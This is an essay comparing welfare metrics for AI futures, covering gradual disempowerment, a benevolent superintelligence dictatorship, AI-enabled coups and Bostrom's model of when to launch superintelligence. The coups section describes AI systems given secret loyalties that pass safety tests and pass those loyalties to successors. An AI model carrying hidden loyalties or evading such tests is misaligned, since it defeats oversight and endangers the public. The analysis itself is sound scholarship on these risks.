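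The median violates separability, which is a reason to avoid it. Under this condition, discussed in *Social Welfare Functionals and Interpersonal Comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2001), people who fare equally well in both futures shouldn't affect the choice. Suppose future A gives two people 1 and 9, future B gives them 4 and 5, and a third person's life is the same either way. If the third person is at 0, the medians are 1 and 4, and B wins. If the third person is at 10, the medians are 9 and 5, and A wins. The verdict on the AI economy could therefore depend on whether a community that had nothing to do with it is poor or rich. Leximin chooses B in both cases. For three or more people, leximin is the only rule that satisfies separability, anonymity, strong Pareto and a minimal preference for equality while using purely ordinal comparisons.

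### A higher median can leave most people worse off

The median person can gain even if most people don't, because the median person in one future needn't be the median person in another. People often read "the median person gains" as "most people gain".

If three people with welfare 1, 2 and 3 move to 3, 1 and 2 respectively, the median stays at 2. The worst-off level and the total don't change either, but two of the three people are worse off.

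However, "better for most people" can't replace the median as a metric, because it sometimes gives no ranking. If three people's welfare levels go from 1, 2 and 3 to 3, 1 and 2, then to 2, 3 and 1, and then back to 1, 2 and 3, each move makes two of them worse off, yet everyone ends up where they started. This is a version of Condorcet's voting paradox.

In the main example, replacing the frozen future (1, 4, 4, 9, 16) with disempowerment (1, 1, 9, 25, 100) raises the median from 4 to 9, but the lists don't show how each group's welfare changes. At least one of the five groups must lose, since two groups end at 1 and only one starts there. As many as three groups, or 60 per cent of people, can lose even though the median more than doubles. This happens if the group at 16 falls to 9, the group at 9 and one of the groups at 4 fall to 1, and the other two groups rise to 25 and 100. Three groups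 can lose only if today's best-off fifth is among them, which could happen if they lived on professional salaries rather than on assets.

The optimistic argument is meant for someone living now who wonders how gradual disempowerment would affect them, but they can't learn that from a forecast of median welfare.

### Losing power without losing welfare

Suppose the optimists are right that the transfers last, nobody dies early and the median person's welfare rises to 25. Some people would still object that humanity had lost something important. BlueDot's *Gradual Disempowerment Summary* describes such a world in 2040, with plenty of money, personalised entertainment and charming AI companions. You have no job and no power to do anything in the world, and you can barely form connections with other people, who are busy with their chatbots. The picture is effective, but it doesn't cleanly test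 whether humanity has lost something besides welfare, because part of what is wrong there is loneliness, which makes a life go worse.

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three forms of disempowerment. Domination is being under someone's illegitimate power. Incapacitation is losing the ability to build a good life for oneself, for example by getting food and shelter or forming friendships. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the direction of civilisation. Bales writes about AI systems that seize power, and mostly sets aside how bad each form would be, but the distinctions also apply to gradual disempowerment.

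The optimistic argument is strongest when it describes disenfranchisement without incapacitation, in which the median person keeps the power they use every day but loses their part in something that humanity had only collectively. Whether they would also be dominated depends on what "dominated" means. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) summarises the philosopher Philip Pettit's account, on which you are unfree if someone merely has the capacity to interfere with you arbitrarily. People who live on the goodwill of AI systems or their owners would be unfree in this sense even if nobody ever interfered.

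A welfarist can answer that the welfare scores already include this concern. Welfare, as Blackorby and colleagues define it, includes liberty and autonomy. If dependence makes a life worse, the median person's score should be below 25, and the remaining disagreement is about how far below. According to the same paper's summary, the economist Amartya Sen goes further and understands welfare as the set of lives a person can actually choose, so a loss of options is by definition a loss of welfare. And if people value power as insurance against later mistreatment, the probability that the transfers last already accounts for that value.

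This answer works well for autonomy in daily life but less well for culture. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* also describes a form of power, identified by the political theorist Steven Lukes, that shapes what people want so that they report no grievance. If AI-made culture taught people not to mind their dependence, a survey of life satisfaction would not show a problem. Anyone who measures welfare by satisfaction would have to accept that result. Those who think a good life includes other things could reject it, but they would then have to say how much those things are worth.

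Barnett's example of the aristocrats applies here too. Few people think the world became worse because dukes lost their power, even leaving aside what everyone else gained. This suggests that whether power is valuable depends on who holds it. A defender of human power can reply that the dukes' power was illegitimate, while humanity's control over its own future is legitimate. But this reply relies on a principle about who should rule, which needs its own defence.

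Anyone who makes this objection must be willing to accept lower welfare to keep self-government. They might face a choice between tool AI, where the median person has a welfare of 16 and people still govern themselves, and a future where the median person has a secure 25 but nobody can overrule the AI systems. Both figures already include autonomy. Someone might choose tool AI because the worst-off people do better under it in the original example. If they would still choose it when everyone in the other future had 25, they value self-government for something other than welfare.

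## Is a benevolent dictatorship good for the worst-off?

In the running example, the worst-off fifth of humanity has a welfare of 4 under a benevolent dictatorship, compared with 1 in the frozen future and 9 with tool AI. The 4 is based on the assumption that the ruler mostly means well. But people who help someone gain control of an obedient superintelligence can't be sure how that person will use it, and they can't replace the ruler afterwards. So whether the dictatorship is good for the worst-off depends on how likely a cruel ruler is, and on how much a small chance of one should count.

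### Why secure power might make rulers kinder

*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (Herd, 2026), an essay on LessWrong, makes an unusually optimistic case about concentrated power over artificial superintelligence (ASI). Herd thinks that most people, including most powerful people, wish others more good than ill. Rulers have caused enormous suffering, but in Herd's view they did so mainly because kindness was expensive, because they were afraid, or because they were badly informed. Russian nobles would have impoverished themselves by freeing their serfs. Many monarchs risked torture and death if they lost power. Famines under dictators killed far more people through bad management than through malice.

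A ruler with a loyal superintelligence and no rivals would have none of these problems. They wouldn't need anyone's labour or land, nobody could overthrow them, and they could get honest advice from the AI. They could make every subject richer than a king with a single instruction, so even a ruler who cared only slightly about strangers might do a great deal for them.

Herd also expects such rulers to improve with time, because complete security would free them from the fear and competition that make people worse. Improvement is especially likely if they have centuries to reflect and an adviser who tells them the truth. Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99%, and the chance of a very bad one at 1 to 10%, but more or less admits that these are guesses, having found almost no earlier analysis of the question.

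Herd calls an outcome "good" if it has high "sum approval" from the people living in it and from thoughtful people today. Because approval is summed, an outcome may still count as good if four fifths of humanity love their ruler and one fifth is miserable. A 99% chance of a good outcome is therefore little assurance that the worst-off will do well.

### The case against spreading AI widely

Herd doesn't think concentrated power is safe, and would prefer to slow down or pause AI development. The essay defends concentration mainly as less bad than giving many people AI that can invent weapons and build still better AI, because someone vicious would eventually use it. Defence would have to beat offence in every field, since one exception would be enough for a catastrophe. Reliable protection would probably require watching everyone, and whoever did the watching would hold the concentrated power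 that spreading AI was supposed to prevent.

Herd and the LessWrong user cousin_it debated this in *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few…* (Herd and cousin_it, 2026), revising their statements over about ten rounds before publishing. cousin_it argues that the capability needed to threaten the whole world keeps rising because defences improve too. For example, someone else's AI can find a cure for a virus made in a basement, and police drones can shoot down an assassin's drone. cousin_it expects "the big guy with the big AI" to detect and prevent threats such as nuclear weapons.

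That last step concedes a lot, because an actor strong enough to stop every serious threat is probably strong enough to dominate everyone else, as Herd points out. But Herd's argument requires at least one weapon that is cheap, devastating and impossible to stop, and nobody knows whether such a weapon will exist. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats neither concentrated nor widespread access as automatically safe. It argues that the result depends on whether people can hold those in charge to account and contest their decisions.

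In the comments, Herd concluded that the two statements were compatible, since cousin_it mainly warns against putting an elite in charge and Herd mainly warns against giving everyone an AI that could take over the world. Herd wrote, "We should do neither." They still disagreed about how a sole ruler would behave.

### The people a ruler cares about least

cousin_it thinks subjects generally fare worse the more absolute and less accountable their ruler's power is. King Leopold II of Belgium was good to Belgians and, during the same years, horrible to the Congolese. Herd answers that Leopold wanted rubber, and that a ruler with superintelligence wouldn't need to exploit anyone. But cousin_it doubts that being unneeded is any protection. A very rich ruler might happily spare some resources for their favourite creatures, and these might not be us. They could create new beings they like better,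 or keep some people and discard the rest.

Leopold matters for the worst-off metric because he treated two groups so differently. Herd's test for a "basically good" person is whether their goodwill outweighs their ill will, and someone can easily pass it while despising one religion or ethnic group. The average depends on how the ruler feels about people in general, but the worst-off metric depends on how they treat the group they like least. A well-meaning ruler can also do harm, as in cousin_it's example of one who imposes conversion therapy on gay people for ideological reasons.

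Herd's main answer is that even a bigoted ruler would have centuries to reconsider. One commenter replied that comfort breeds complacency, and that the ruler might first do something irreversible, such as asking the AI to alter the ruler's mind in a way that ends all doubt. To model this, suppose that each year a ruler has a small chance r of starting to reflect seriously and a small chance s of ruling out reflection for good. The chance that reflection comes first is r/(r + s). If r is 2% and s is 1%, that chance is two in three, whether the ruler has a thousand years or a million. A longer reign makes it nearly certain that one of the two will happen, but has almost no effect on which happens first.

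### What power does to people

Psychologists have studied power mostly in experiments and workplaces, where the stakes are tiny by comparison. Some of their results support Herd. According to *Taming the Lion*, an article on power and conflict, powerful people in several settings seem to attack others only when they are already inclined to do harm or when their position is insecure. *Who Cries Wolf, and When?* cites an earlier finding that leaders behaved more selfishly when their positions were unstable than when they were secure. In the four studies of *When the Boss Feels Inadequate*, people with power became aggressive if they felt incompetent, but not after the researchers boosted their self-worth. A ruler who can't be overthrown would have less to fear, but they might still feel incompetent next to a machine that does everything better than they do.

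Security doesn't help with people who are inclined to do harm anyway, and power may bring out that inclination. *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), a meta-analysis of 813 samples with nearly 270,000 participants, found that power goes with more attention to rewards, more positive feelings and less inhibited behaviour. Its lead author, Tyler Sabey, compares power to caffeine in the W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why power makes people bolder* (2026) because it strengthens existing tendencies. Powerful people are more likely to help others, but research also links power to aggression and sexual harassment.

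If power amplifies both kindness and cruelty, its average effect could be close to zero. Zhu, He and Sun (2024), in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, pooled 48 papers with 14,871 participants and found that temporarily feeling powerful had no significant effect on helpful behaviour overall. This is mildly reassuring about the typical ruler but much less so about the worst one, because amplification makes the extremes more extreme even if the average doesn't change.

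The historical record looks worse for Herd, but much of it reflects problems that superintelligence might solve. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), in *The Personalist Penalty*, found that growth in 176 countries from 1961 to 2010 averaged 2.4% a year in democracies, 2.31% in autocracies with working institutions, and 1.37% in "personalist" autocracies, where an individual or small elite holds power. Rizio and Skali (2020), in *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, looked at 133 countries since 1858 and found that autocrats with good growth records are no more common than chance would predict. Blattman and colleagues attribute the slower growth under personalist rule to some mix of low private investment, poor public services and conflict. A ruler whose machines do all the work might avoid all three, so these studies are weak evidence about how such a ruler would perform.

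Evidence on repression is more relevant. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues, in *Personalization of power and repression in dictatorships*, found that repression increases as a dictator concentrates power in their own hands. Blattman and colleagues remark in passing that personalist dictatorships aren't necessarily more repressive, but Frantz and colleagues measured this directly. Herd can reply that these dictators feared being overthrown. Nearly all dictators do, so it is hard to learn from history what one without that fear would do.

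*The dictator effect* (2014) argues that dictators make worse economic policy the longer they stay in office, partly because people stop telling them the truth and partly because winning changes their personality. An honest AI adviser could solve the information problem if the ruler wants honesty, but cousin_it expects rulers to demand a yes-man, as they always have. Better information also wouldn't obviously prevent the change in personality, which is the opposite of what Herd predicts.

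### Who would end up in control

Even if most people would rule well, the person who wins control isn't chosen at random. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways advanced AI could help one person or a small group seize a state. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. Someone inside an AI company could give its systems secret loyalties, and those systems would pass tests and then train their successors to have the same loyalties. Or a few executives or officials could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for strategy, hacking and weapons design.

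In each case, AI removes the need for human accomplices. Today's dictators depend on people who can refuse an order, so a plan that horrifies nearly everyone is hard to carry out. After an AI-enabled coup, the ruler could replace even the allies who helped them win. Davidson and colleagues warn that this could lead to atrocities and permanent rule. They make no claim about how many people would attempt such a coup, but say that some might do so to prevent an outcome those people consider worse. They also think that countermeasures, such as audits for hidden loyalties and access for several independent parties, could make the risk very low if work on them starts early.

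The risk of a cruel dictator depends partly on how much more likely cruel people are than others to gain power. As a rough calculation, suppose one person in a hundred would be cruel with absolute power, and that such people are k times as likely as anyone else to get it. The chance of a cruel ruler is then k/(k + 99), which is 1% if k is 1, about 2.9% if k is 3, and about 9% if k is 10. Herd thinks that fewer than 1% of people are sadistic towards most others but that malevolent people are overrepresented in positions of power, which fits a 1 to 10% chance of a cruel ruler. *Cheating at the Top* gives one reason to expect overrepresentation. A dominant personality helps people acquire power, and it also explains dishonesty more consistently than power itself does.

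### A small chance of a cruel ruler

If the ruler turns out to be cruel, the welfare of the worst-off fifth falls from 4 to −100, while the other fifths stay at 16, 25, 25 and 25. The average falls from 19 to −1.8. If the chance of a cruel ruler is c, the expected average is 19 − 20.8c and the expected worst-off level is 4 − 104c. The median is 25 whatever c is, because the median person is not among the victims.

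| Chance of a cruel ruler | Median | Expected average | Expected worst-off level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25 | 19 | 4 |
| 1% | 25 | 18.8 | 3.0 |
| 2.9% | 25 | 18.4 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 25 | 16.9 | −6.4 |
| 28% | 25 | 13.2 | −25.1 |

The dictatorship's expected average stays above tool AI's 13.2 until c reaches about 28%, well above Herd's highest estimate. Its expected worst-off level is below tool AI's 9 from the start, and it falls below the frozen future's 1 once c passes about 2.9%. Someone who fully accepts the essay's forecast should therefore prefer the dictatorship to both alternatives if they care about the average, but if they care about the worst-off, they can't tell whether it is better than even a freeze, because Herd's range includes values of c on both sides of 2.9%.

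The 2.9% threshold depends on how bad a cruel ruler would be. If the worst-off fifth falls to −L, the threshold is 3/(4 + L). This is between 1% and 10% for any L from 26 to 296, so the conclusion doesn't depend on setting L to exactly 100. The 2.9% also assumes that the frozen future carries no risk of cruel rule, which is too generous, since people set up cruel regimes long before AI. If a freeze had a 1% chance of ending in the same horror, c could reach about 3.9% before the dictatorship looked worse for the worst-off.

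The same goes for Herd's comparison with widespread AI. If competition between many AI owners would favour the most vicious of them, as Herd expects, the worst-off could face more danger with widespread AI than under a single ruler. Ranking futures by the welfare of the worst-off makes the extreme bad outcomes decisive, but it doesn't show which future is more likely to produce them.

Averaging the worst-off level over good and bad cases is also a choice. A more cautious rule would judge each option by the worst-off person in its worst possible case, so any c above zero would count the same as c = 1. Because that rule ignores probabilities and nearly every option could conceivably end in disaster, it gives little help in choosing between them. At the other extreme, if nobody had any idea which group the ruler would target, each person's expected welfare would be 19 − 20.8c, the same as the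 average. But minorities whom powerful people already dislike would have good reason to think they would be the ones at −100.

### What the worst-off metric leaves out

Suppose the cruel ruler torments 1% of people instead of a fifth. Even if this were certain to happen, it would lower the average by only about 1 point, because the victims are such a small share of the population. The worst-off level would still fall by 104 points, even if there were only one victim. Many people will think the average gives far too little weight to this suffering. But the worst-off metric errs in the other direction, because it treats one victim and a billion equally except to break ties.

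It also ignores any gain to others, however large, as in the earlier example of the pill and the headaches. Defenders of the metric can reply that nobody else's complaint would be as strong, since those who miss out would still be better off than those at the bottom. They can also say that such conflicts are rare, because winners who gain a great deal could easily compensate the losers. The second reply works in a society that makes such transfers, but not under a ruler who doesn't want to make them.

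Leximin also has a technical fault: it violates continuity, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among the conditions that a ranking might satisfy. Continuity requires that if one outcome is better than another, it stays better after a small enough change to everyone's welfare. In the running example, the frozen future beats disempowerment only on a tie-break. Disempowerment would win if the frozen future's worst-off group had 0.999 instead of 1, a difference too small for anyone ever to measure. A rule that gives strong but limited priority to the badly off doesn't have this problem.

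The answer also depends on whether "the worst-off" means a group or an individual. Within the real bottom fifth of humanity, some children have illnesses that make their lives short and almost constantly painful. Suppose the worst-off individual in the frozen future has a welfare of −50, and a kind ruler's superintelligence would cure every such illness and leave nobody below 4. Then the dictatorship has the higher expected worst-off level as long as c is below about 52%. So the worst-off metric is not always the cautious choice. It makes a small risk of tyranny look unacceptable when applied to large groups, as Rawls applied his principle, but it can favor a large gamble to rescue the few people whose lives are already terrible when applied to individuals.

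### The empty world

Nobody is worst-off in a world without people, so the metric needs an extra rule to rank extinction. One simple rule scores an empty world as zero, because it is neither good nor bad for anyone. But under that rule, a world where ten billion people flourish and one has a life worth −1 ranks below an empty world.

The difficulty remains even if the empty world has no score. Adding people to a population can never raise its lowest welfare level, and it will lower that level if any newcomer is worse off than everyone before them. Under maximin alone, having another generation can therefore only be neutral or bad, however well most of its members would live.

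One reply is to use the worst-off metric only to compare futures that contain the same people, and to find another principle for the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the two problems this way when it explains the competing views. This reply is consistent, but the metric wouldn't apply to most long-run questions, because different AI futures would soon contain different people.

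Another reply is that a ranking of outcomes doesn't settle what anyone may do because, as the same entry notes, it can be combined with other moral rules, including limits on how we may treat people. Someone could think an empty world better in this one sense and still hold that killing people is forbidden. Extinction today also wouldn't produce a world that had always been empty. Billions of people would die early, which would make their lives go worse. This reply is convincing about killing but less so about humanity ending peacefully because everyone chose to have no children. A defender of the metric must either accept that such an ending would be better than a flourishing world with one tormented person in it, or give up absolute priority for the worst-off.

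### Futures of extreme suffering

Some people would accept the first option because of suffering-focused ethics rather than maximin. Suffering-focused views put preventing suffering, especially extreme suffering, ahead of creating happiness. People who hold them often worry less about extinction than about "s-risks", futures with suffering on a vast scale. Herd uses the same term for what would happen if a truly horrible person gained absolute power.

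Someone who doesn't hold such a view can still think that some futures are worse than extinction. Herrington's list of endgames also puts its two futures of misery below "Everyone dies". When nearly everyone suffers, the average, median and worst-off metrics all rank such a future below extinction. Their rankings differ when only a minority suffers.

An obedient superintelligence could make such a future worse than past tyrannies. Victims have sometimes escaped, guards have sometimes disobeyed, and every tyrant so far has died. A ruler with loyal machines could prevent all three, and could use advanced medicine to keep victims alive. On a scale that measures whole lives, −100 may then be far too mild. If the score is −1,000 instead, a 0.3% chance of cruelty, rather than 2.9%, is enough to make the dictatorship worse than a freeze for the worst-off.

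Under suffering-focused views, unlike maximin, the number of people who suffer matters. A strict version holds that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering, so the best future is the one with the least of it. This doesn't rule out a dictatorship, since the present world contains extreme suffering too. Suppose 1% of people suffer extremely in the frozen future, a kind ruler would end all such suffering, and a cruel one would inflict suffering just as bad on 20%. The dictatorship then has less expected suffering if c, the chance of a cruel ruler, is below 5%. If the cruel ruler's victims suffered ten times as much, c would have to be below 0.5%. But the strict version ranks an empty world above a flourishing one with a single tormented life, as maximin does if an empty world scores zero.

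A moderate version gives suffering extra weight but still allows enough positive welfare to outweigh it. If each unit of welfare below zero counts ten times, the cruel dictatorship's average becomes −181.8, and the expected average falls below tool AI's 13.2 once c passes about 2.9%, instead of 28%. A world with one person at −100, which now counts as −1,000, is still better than an empty one if more than 40 others live at 25.

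## How much risk should people alive today accept for superintelligence?

The worst-off metric can let a small chance of torment outweigh large gains for nearly everyone else. A person-affecting metric can instead strongly favor accepting risk, because everyone it counts will die within about a century if nothing changes. Using such a metric, Bostrom (2026) concludes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that these people should often accept a great deal of extinction risk for a chance at much longer lives. This shocked some readers because Bostrom is one of the philosophers who made extinction from AI a serious subject.

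He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He thinks people who compare it to Russian roulette forget that not building it is also dangerous. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

### The 97% threshold

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (about 73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, he supposes, medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that constant risk, people would live roughly 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

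If launching has a probability x of killing everyone at once, people can expect (1 − x) × 1,400 more years. This is more than 40 years as long as x is below about 97%. If each year after the launch is twice as good as a year now, the threshold rises to 98.6%.

The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would drop to 33%. The model also assumes that everyone gets the new medicine, which a commenter under the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* doubted. If only a tenth of people get it and the rest keep their 40 years, a successful launch gives an average of 176 years, and the threshold is 77%. If one person in a hundred gets it, the threshold is 25%. In both cases the median person gains no years, so no risk would be worth taking on the median metric.

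Death is also the worst possible outcome in this model. In the same discussion, cousin_it objected that an AI that obeys a few powerful people could leave everyone else in permanent servitude. Suppose a launch has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and some further chance of giving everyone 1,400 years that are ten times as bad as life now is good. Launching is then better than never launching only if that further chance is below about 7%.

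### How long to wait

"Now or never" is an artificial choice, since safety research may lower the risk. Bostrom's next model therefore lets people choose a launch date. While they wait, each person has a yearly death rate of 1/40, and research removes a fixed percentage of the remaining AI risk each year. If p is the risk today, r is the continuous rate at which it falls, and t is the number of years before launch, a person's expected remaining life is:

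40 × (1 − e^(−t/40)) + e^(−t/40) × (1 − p × e^(−rt)) × 1,400

The first part is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second part is the chance of surviving the wait, times the chance that the launch goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow.

Waiting is better as long as the added safety saves more expected life than is lost to ordinary deaths in the meantime. The two are equal when the risk has fallen to (1/40 − 1/1,400) / (1/40 + r), where r is the continuous rate at which research reduces the risk. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, it is best to launch when the risk reaches about 19%. If it removes 50% a year, the best launch point is 3.4%. If it removes only 1% a year, the best launch point is about 69%, because waiting longer would lose more expected life to ordinary deaths than the slow progress would save.

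Long delays make sense only when safety progress is neither very fast nor very slow. If the risk starts at 50%, the best delay is 1.7 years when research removes 90% of the risk a year, and 9.4 years when it removes 10%. When research removes only 1% a year, it is best not to delay at all.

Bostrom then adds discounting, a better quality of life after launch, and a diminishing value of extra life-years. The delays below are his and assume safety progress of 10% a year. The thresholds follow from his formulas if the only choice is to launch now or never.

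| Assumptions, each added to the ones above | Highest risk worth taking, now or never | Best delay at 20% risk | Best delay at 50% risk | Best delay at 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years only | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Each later year counts 3% less | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | 72% | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
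| Extra life-years have diminishing value | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting has the largest effect on the threshold. At 3% a year, 1,400 years are worth only about 33 and 40 years are worth about 18, so the longer life is worth less than twice as much as the shorter one, instead of 35 times as much. Bostrom uses discounting to mean pure impatience, or caring less about a year simply because it comes later. Anyone who thinks a good year at age 500 matters as much as a good year soon has no reason to discount, so the first row, or something close to it, fits their view.

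A better life after launch makes the best launch date earlier, but only up to a point. With 3% discounting and 10% safety progress, even an infinitely good future wouldn't justify launching at once if the risk were above 34%, because a better future is also more important to reach, and waiting improves the odds of reaching it. If life after launch would be sufficiently better than life before it, discounting favors launching earlier instead of later, since impatient people want the better life sooner.

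The last row uses a curvature of 0.26, from health economics. The value of a life is then proportional to its length raised to the power of 0.74, so 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40 years. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, and with this curvature they are right to refuse. But the curvature estimates come from people thinking about ordinary lifespans, and nobody knows whether they hold for a life of a thousand years.

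### Moving fast, then pausing

Bostrom doesn't expect safety to improve at a steady rate. Until artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, roughly AI that can do nearly anything a person can, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which findings will carry over. Once they have AGI, they can study it directly and use it to help with the research. He assumes that risk would then fall at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for another year, and much more slowly after that.

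On this schedule, the safest time to pause is just after AGI arrives. Suppose that AGI is five years away, the risk today is 20%, and research removes 5% of it a year until then. The best plan is to pause for about nine months once AGI arrives. If people could also speed up development without limit, the best plan would be to build AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise have existed. Bostrom's advice, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach AGI quickly and then take time before launching.

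The advice to hurry depends on that burst of safety progress, which is assumed rather than measured. If researchers learned little from their first months with a real AGI, there would be less reason to rush to build one.

Bostrom also models safety tests that dangerous systems usually fail. With such tests, it is better to launch soon if the system keeps passing, and keep working if it doesn't, than to set a launch date in advance. In one version, the tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and cut the risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another, they shorten the pause by two years. In both versions, the tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

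He warns that a real pause could push work into military or secret projects, or turn into a permanent ban, and says his models don't support any particular policy on their own. He also argues that prioritizing the badly off would shorten the best delay, while medical advances made without superintelligence would lengthen it.

### Ten years of waiting

Suppose launching today has a 20% risk of killing everyone, and ten years of research would remove the risk completely. Launching now gives 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 expected years. With a yearly death rate of 1/40, about 78% of people survive the ten years, so waiting gives about 1,090 expected years after the launch and 9 before it, or 1,099 in total. Launching now is therefore slightly better on the person-affecting metric.

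If a civilisation that survives the launch lasts a billion years, and we count everyone who will ever live, waiting ten years gives up a hundred-millionth of that future. A 20% risk of extinction gives up a fifth of it in expectation, so the gain from waiting is 20 million times the loss. Waiting is still better unless other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, have more than about a 2.2% chance of causing extinction each year.

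This second line of reasoning comes from Bostrom himself. His 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* argues that, impersonally, lowering the risk of extinction matters far more than speeding up technology. Barnett (2026) summarises the argument in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* before disputing it. In his summary, faster progress could save billions of lives at best, but extinction would prevent a future in space with far more than 10²³ lives, so even a minuscule cut in the risk is worth more than saving everyone alive. In the billion-year example, a one-percentage-point cut would be worth a delay of up to ten million years.

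The impersonal result barely depends on the model's details, but the person-affecting one does. Launching now gives only 21 more expected years than waiting, and that margin comes from assuming that everyone is equally likely to die in any year. Under that assumption, 22% of people die in the first decade, while a few live for centuries without any new medicine. In reality, most people die in old age. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people would die in ten years, which is under 8% of humanity. At that lower death rate, waiting would give about 1,300 expected years, easily more than launching now.

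The death rate among people alive today would rise somewhat as they aged, but more than a fifth of them would have to die within the decade for launching now to give more expected years. With realistic death rates, both metrics therefore favour waiting in this example. They still conflict when the risk is smaller. If launching now had a 5% risk and waiting ten years would remove it, launching now would give 1,330 expected years and waiting about 1,300, but the impersonal view would still favour waiting by a huge margin. The average also hides a conflict of interest between old and young people, since an 85-year-old may well die within the decade and a ten-year-old almost certainly won't.

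### What people alive today care about

People alive today care about more than how long they live. Jan Kulveit, commenting on Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, mentioned wanting one's children to be happy, wanting the world not to end, and wanting to live in a world one understands. Bostrom expects concern for relatives to roughly cancel out, because some grandparents would delay superintelligence for their grandchildren while some young adults would hurry it for their parents. That may be right for relatives who are already alive, but it doesn't cover the wish that great-grandchildren will exist at all.

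Another commenter reran the model for people with even a modest wish of this kind, who would give up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations. With an initial risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, they would launch after 11 years instead of 8 months, which would cut the risk at launch from about 19% to about 6%. They could still expect to live for 1,008 years. The case for hurrying therefore holds only if people care very little about their descendants, or at least much less than they care about living past 1,000.

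People disagree about whether those alive today care so little about future generations. The LessWrong user habryka thinks almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if everyone already alive had a happy life. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people in the distant future, whom they often leave with debts. Another participant pointed to falling birth rates, and to a study in which people who were asked directly didn't rate human extinction as uniquely bad. But none of this shows that people are indifferent. Someone can think extinction is very bad without thinking it uniquely bad, and can spend most of their money on themselves while still being willing to give up a tenth of a very long life.

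habryka also asked what the same reasoning would have meant for earlier generations. They were all going to die too, so they should have staked humanity's survival on any reasonable chance of living for centuries. If they had lost, nobody alive today would ever have existed, and a metric that counts only the people alive at the time wouldn't register that as a loss.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström makes a related objection about preferences. He imagines asking an average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He expects most people to find even 1% absurd. This is a guess, and some people might change their minds if they took the prospect seriously. But a planner who overrode such answers for people's own good would be paternalistic and would be risking everyone's lives.

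### Killing 97% of people

In a footnote, Bostrom allows the risk figure to mean the expected fraction of humanity that dies at launch, instead of the chance that everyone does. One commenter objected that this makes the 97% threshold much harder to accept. If a 97% chance of killing everyone is worth taking, so is killing 97% of people for certain to give the other 3% a life of 1,400 years, because that averages 42 years per person, which is still more than 40.

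The commenter added that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the gamble is worse, because the massacre leaves survivors who can have children. Most people find the massacre horrifying, so they should reject the gamble too.

Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only the effect on life expectancy and isn't meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. He also said that killing people may differ morally from letting a technology go ahead. And even if a lottery gave everyone the same chance of being killed, the massacre would leave some people with vastly longer lives than others.

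These replies are reasonable, but each adds something that expected life-years leave out, either a limit on how we may treat people or a concern for how lives turn out relative to one another. A more elaborate model has the same problem. If the best time to launch is when the risk is 19%, the same calculation would permit killing 19% of people to extend everyone else's lives.

The impersonal view faces the same objection. With 10²³ future lives at stake, it would favour killing 97% of people if that lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point. The objection is therefore mainly to adding up welfare with no limits on what may be done to people, and it gives little reason to prefer one of these two metrics to the other.

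### The missing half

Bostrom originally planned to analyse the impersonal view as well. In a preface to the forum version, he says he left it for future work, "which might never get done". Häggström finds this infuriating. He thinks the omission lets Bostrom disown the conclusion while others use it to justify racing ahead, and that researchers are responsible for which half of an analysis they publish first. Kulveit likewise expects people to quote the surgery comparison and forget the assumptions behind it.

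Bostrom replied that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may deserve some weight alongside other views, and that it helps to work out each view's implications separately. He pointed out that he had focused mostly on the implications of the impersonal view in several earlier papers. This is a fair defence of the method, and the paper's subtitle does limit its scope to "existing people".

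The surgery comparison is harder to defend, because the paper's conclusion calls it the appropriate one without adding "for people who count only those alive today". A patient who dies in surgery has usually agreed to the operation and is survived by other people, whereas a failed launch would kill people who never agreed to it and leave nobody to come after them. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a step, and he criticises the paper for ignoring consent. Bostrom responded to a similar complaint by saying that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform a decision, whoever makes it.

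Häggström also overstates how reckless the models' optimal policies are when he notes that they sometimes include an immediate launch at a 95% risk. In the basic timing model, launching immediately at that risk is best only if safety research makes no progress at all. With 3% discounting, the best choice in that case is never to launch.

### Barnett's case for speed

Weeks before Bostrom's paper appeared, Barnett argued for putting people alive today first. He thinks we know too little about the distant future to demand large sacrifices from living people for its sake. Experts can't even agree on what a housing policy will do over the next 20 or 30 years. In the discussion of Bostrom's paper, habryka answers that extinction is an exception, because if nobody is alive in 2050, we can easily predict that nobody will be alive in 3050.

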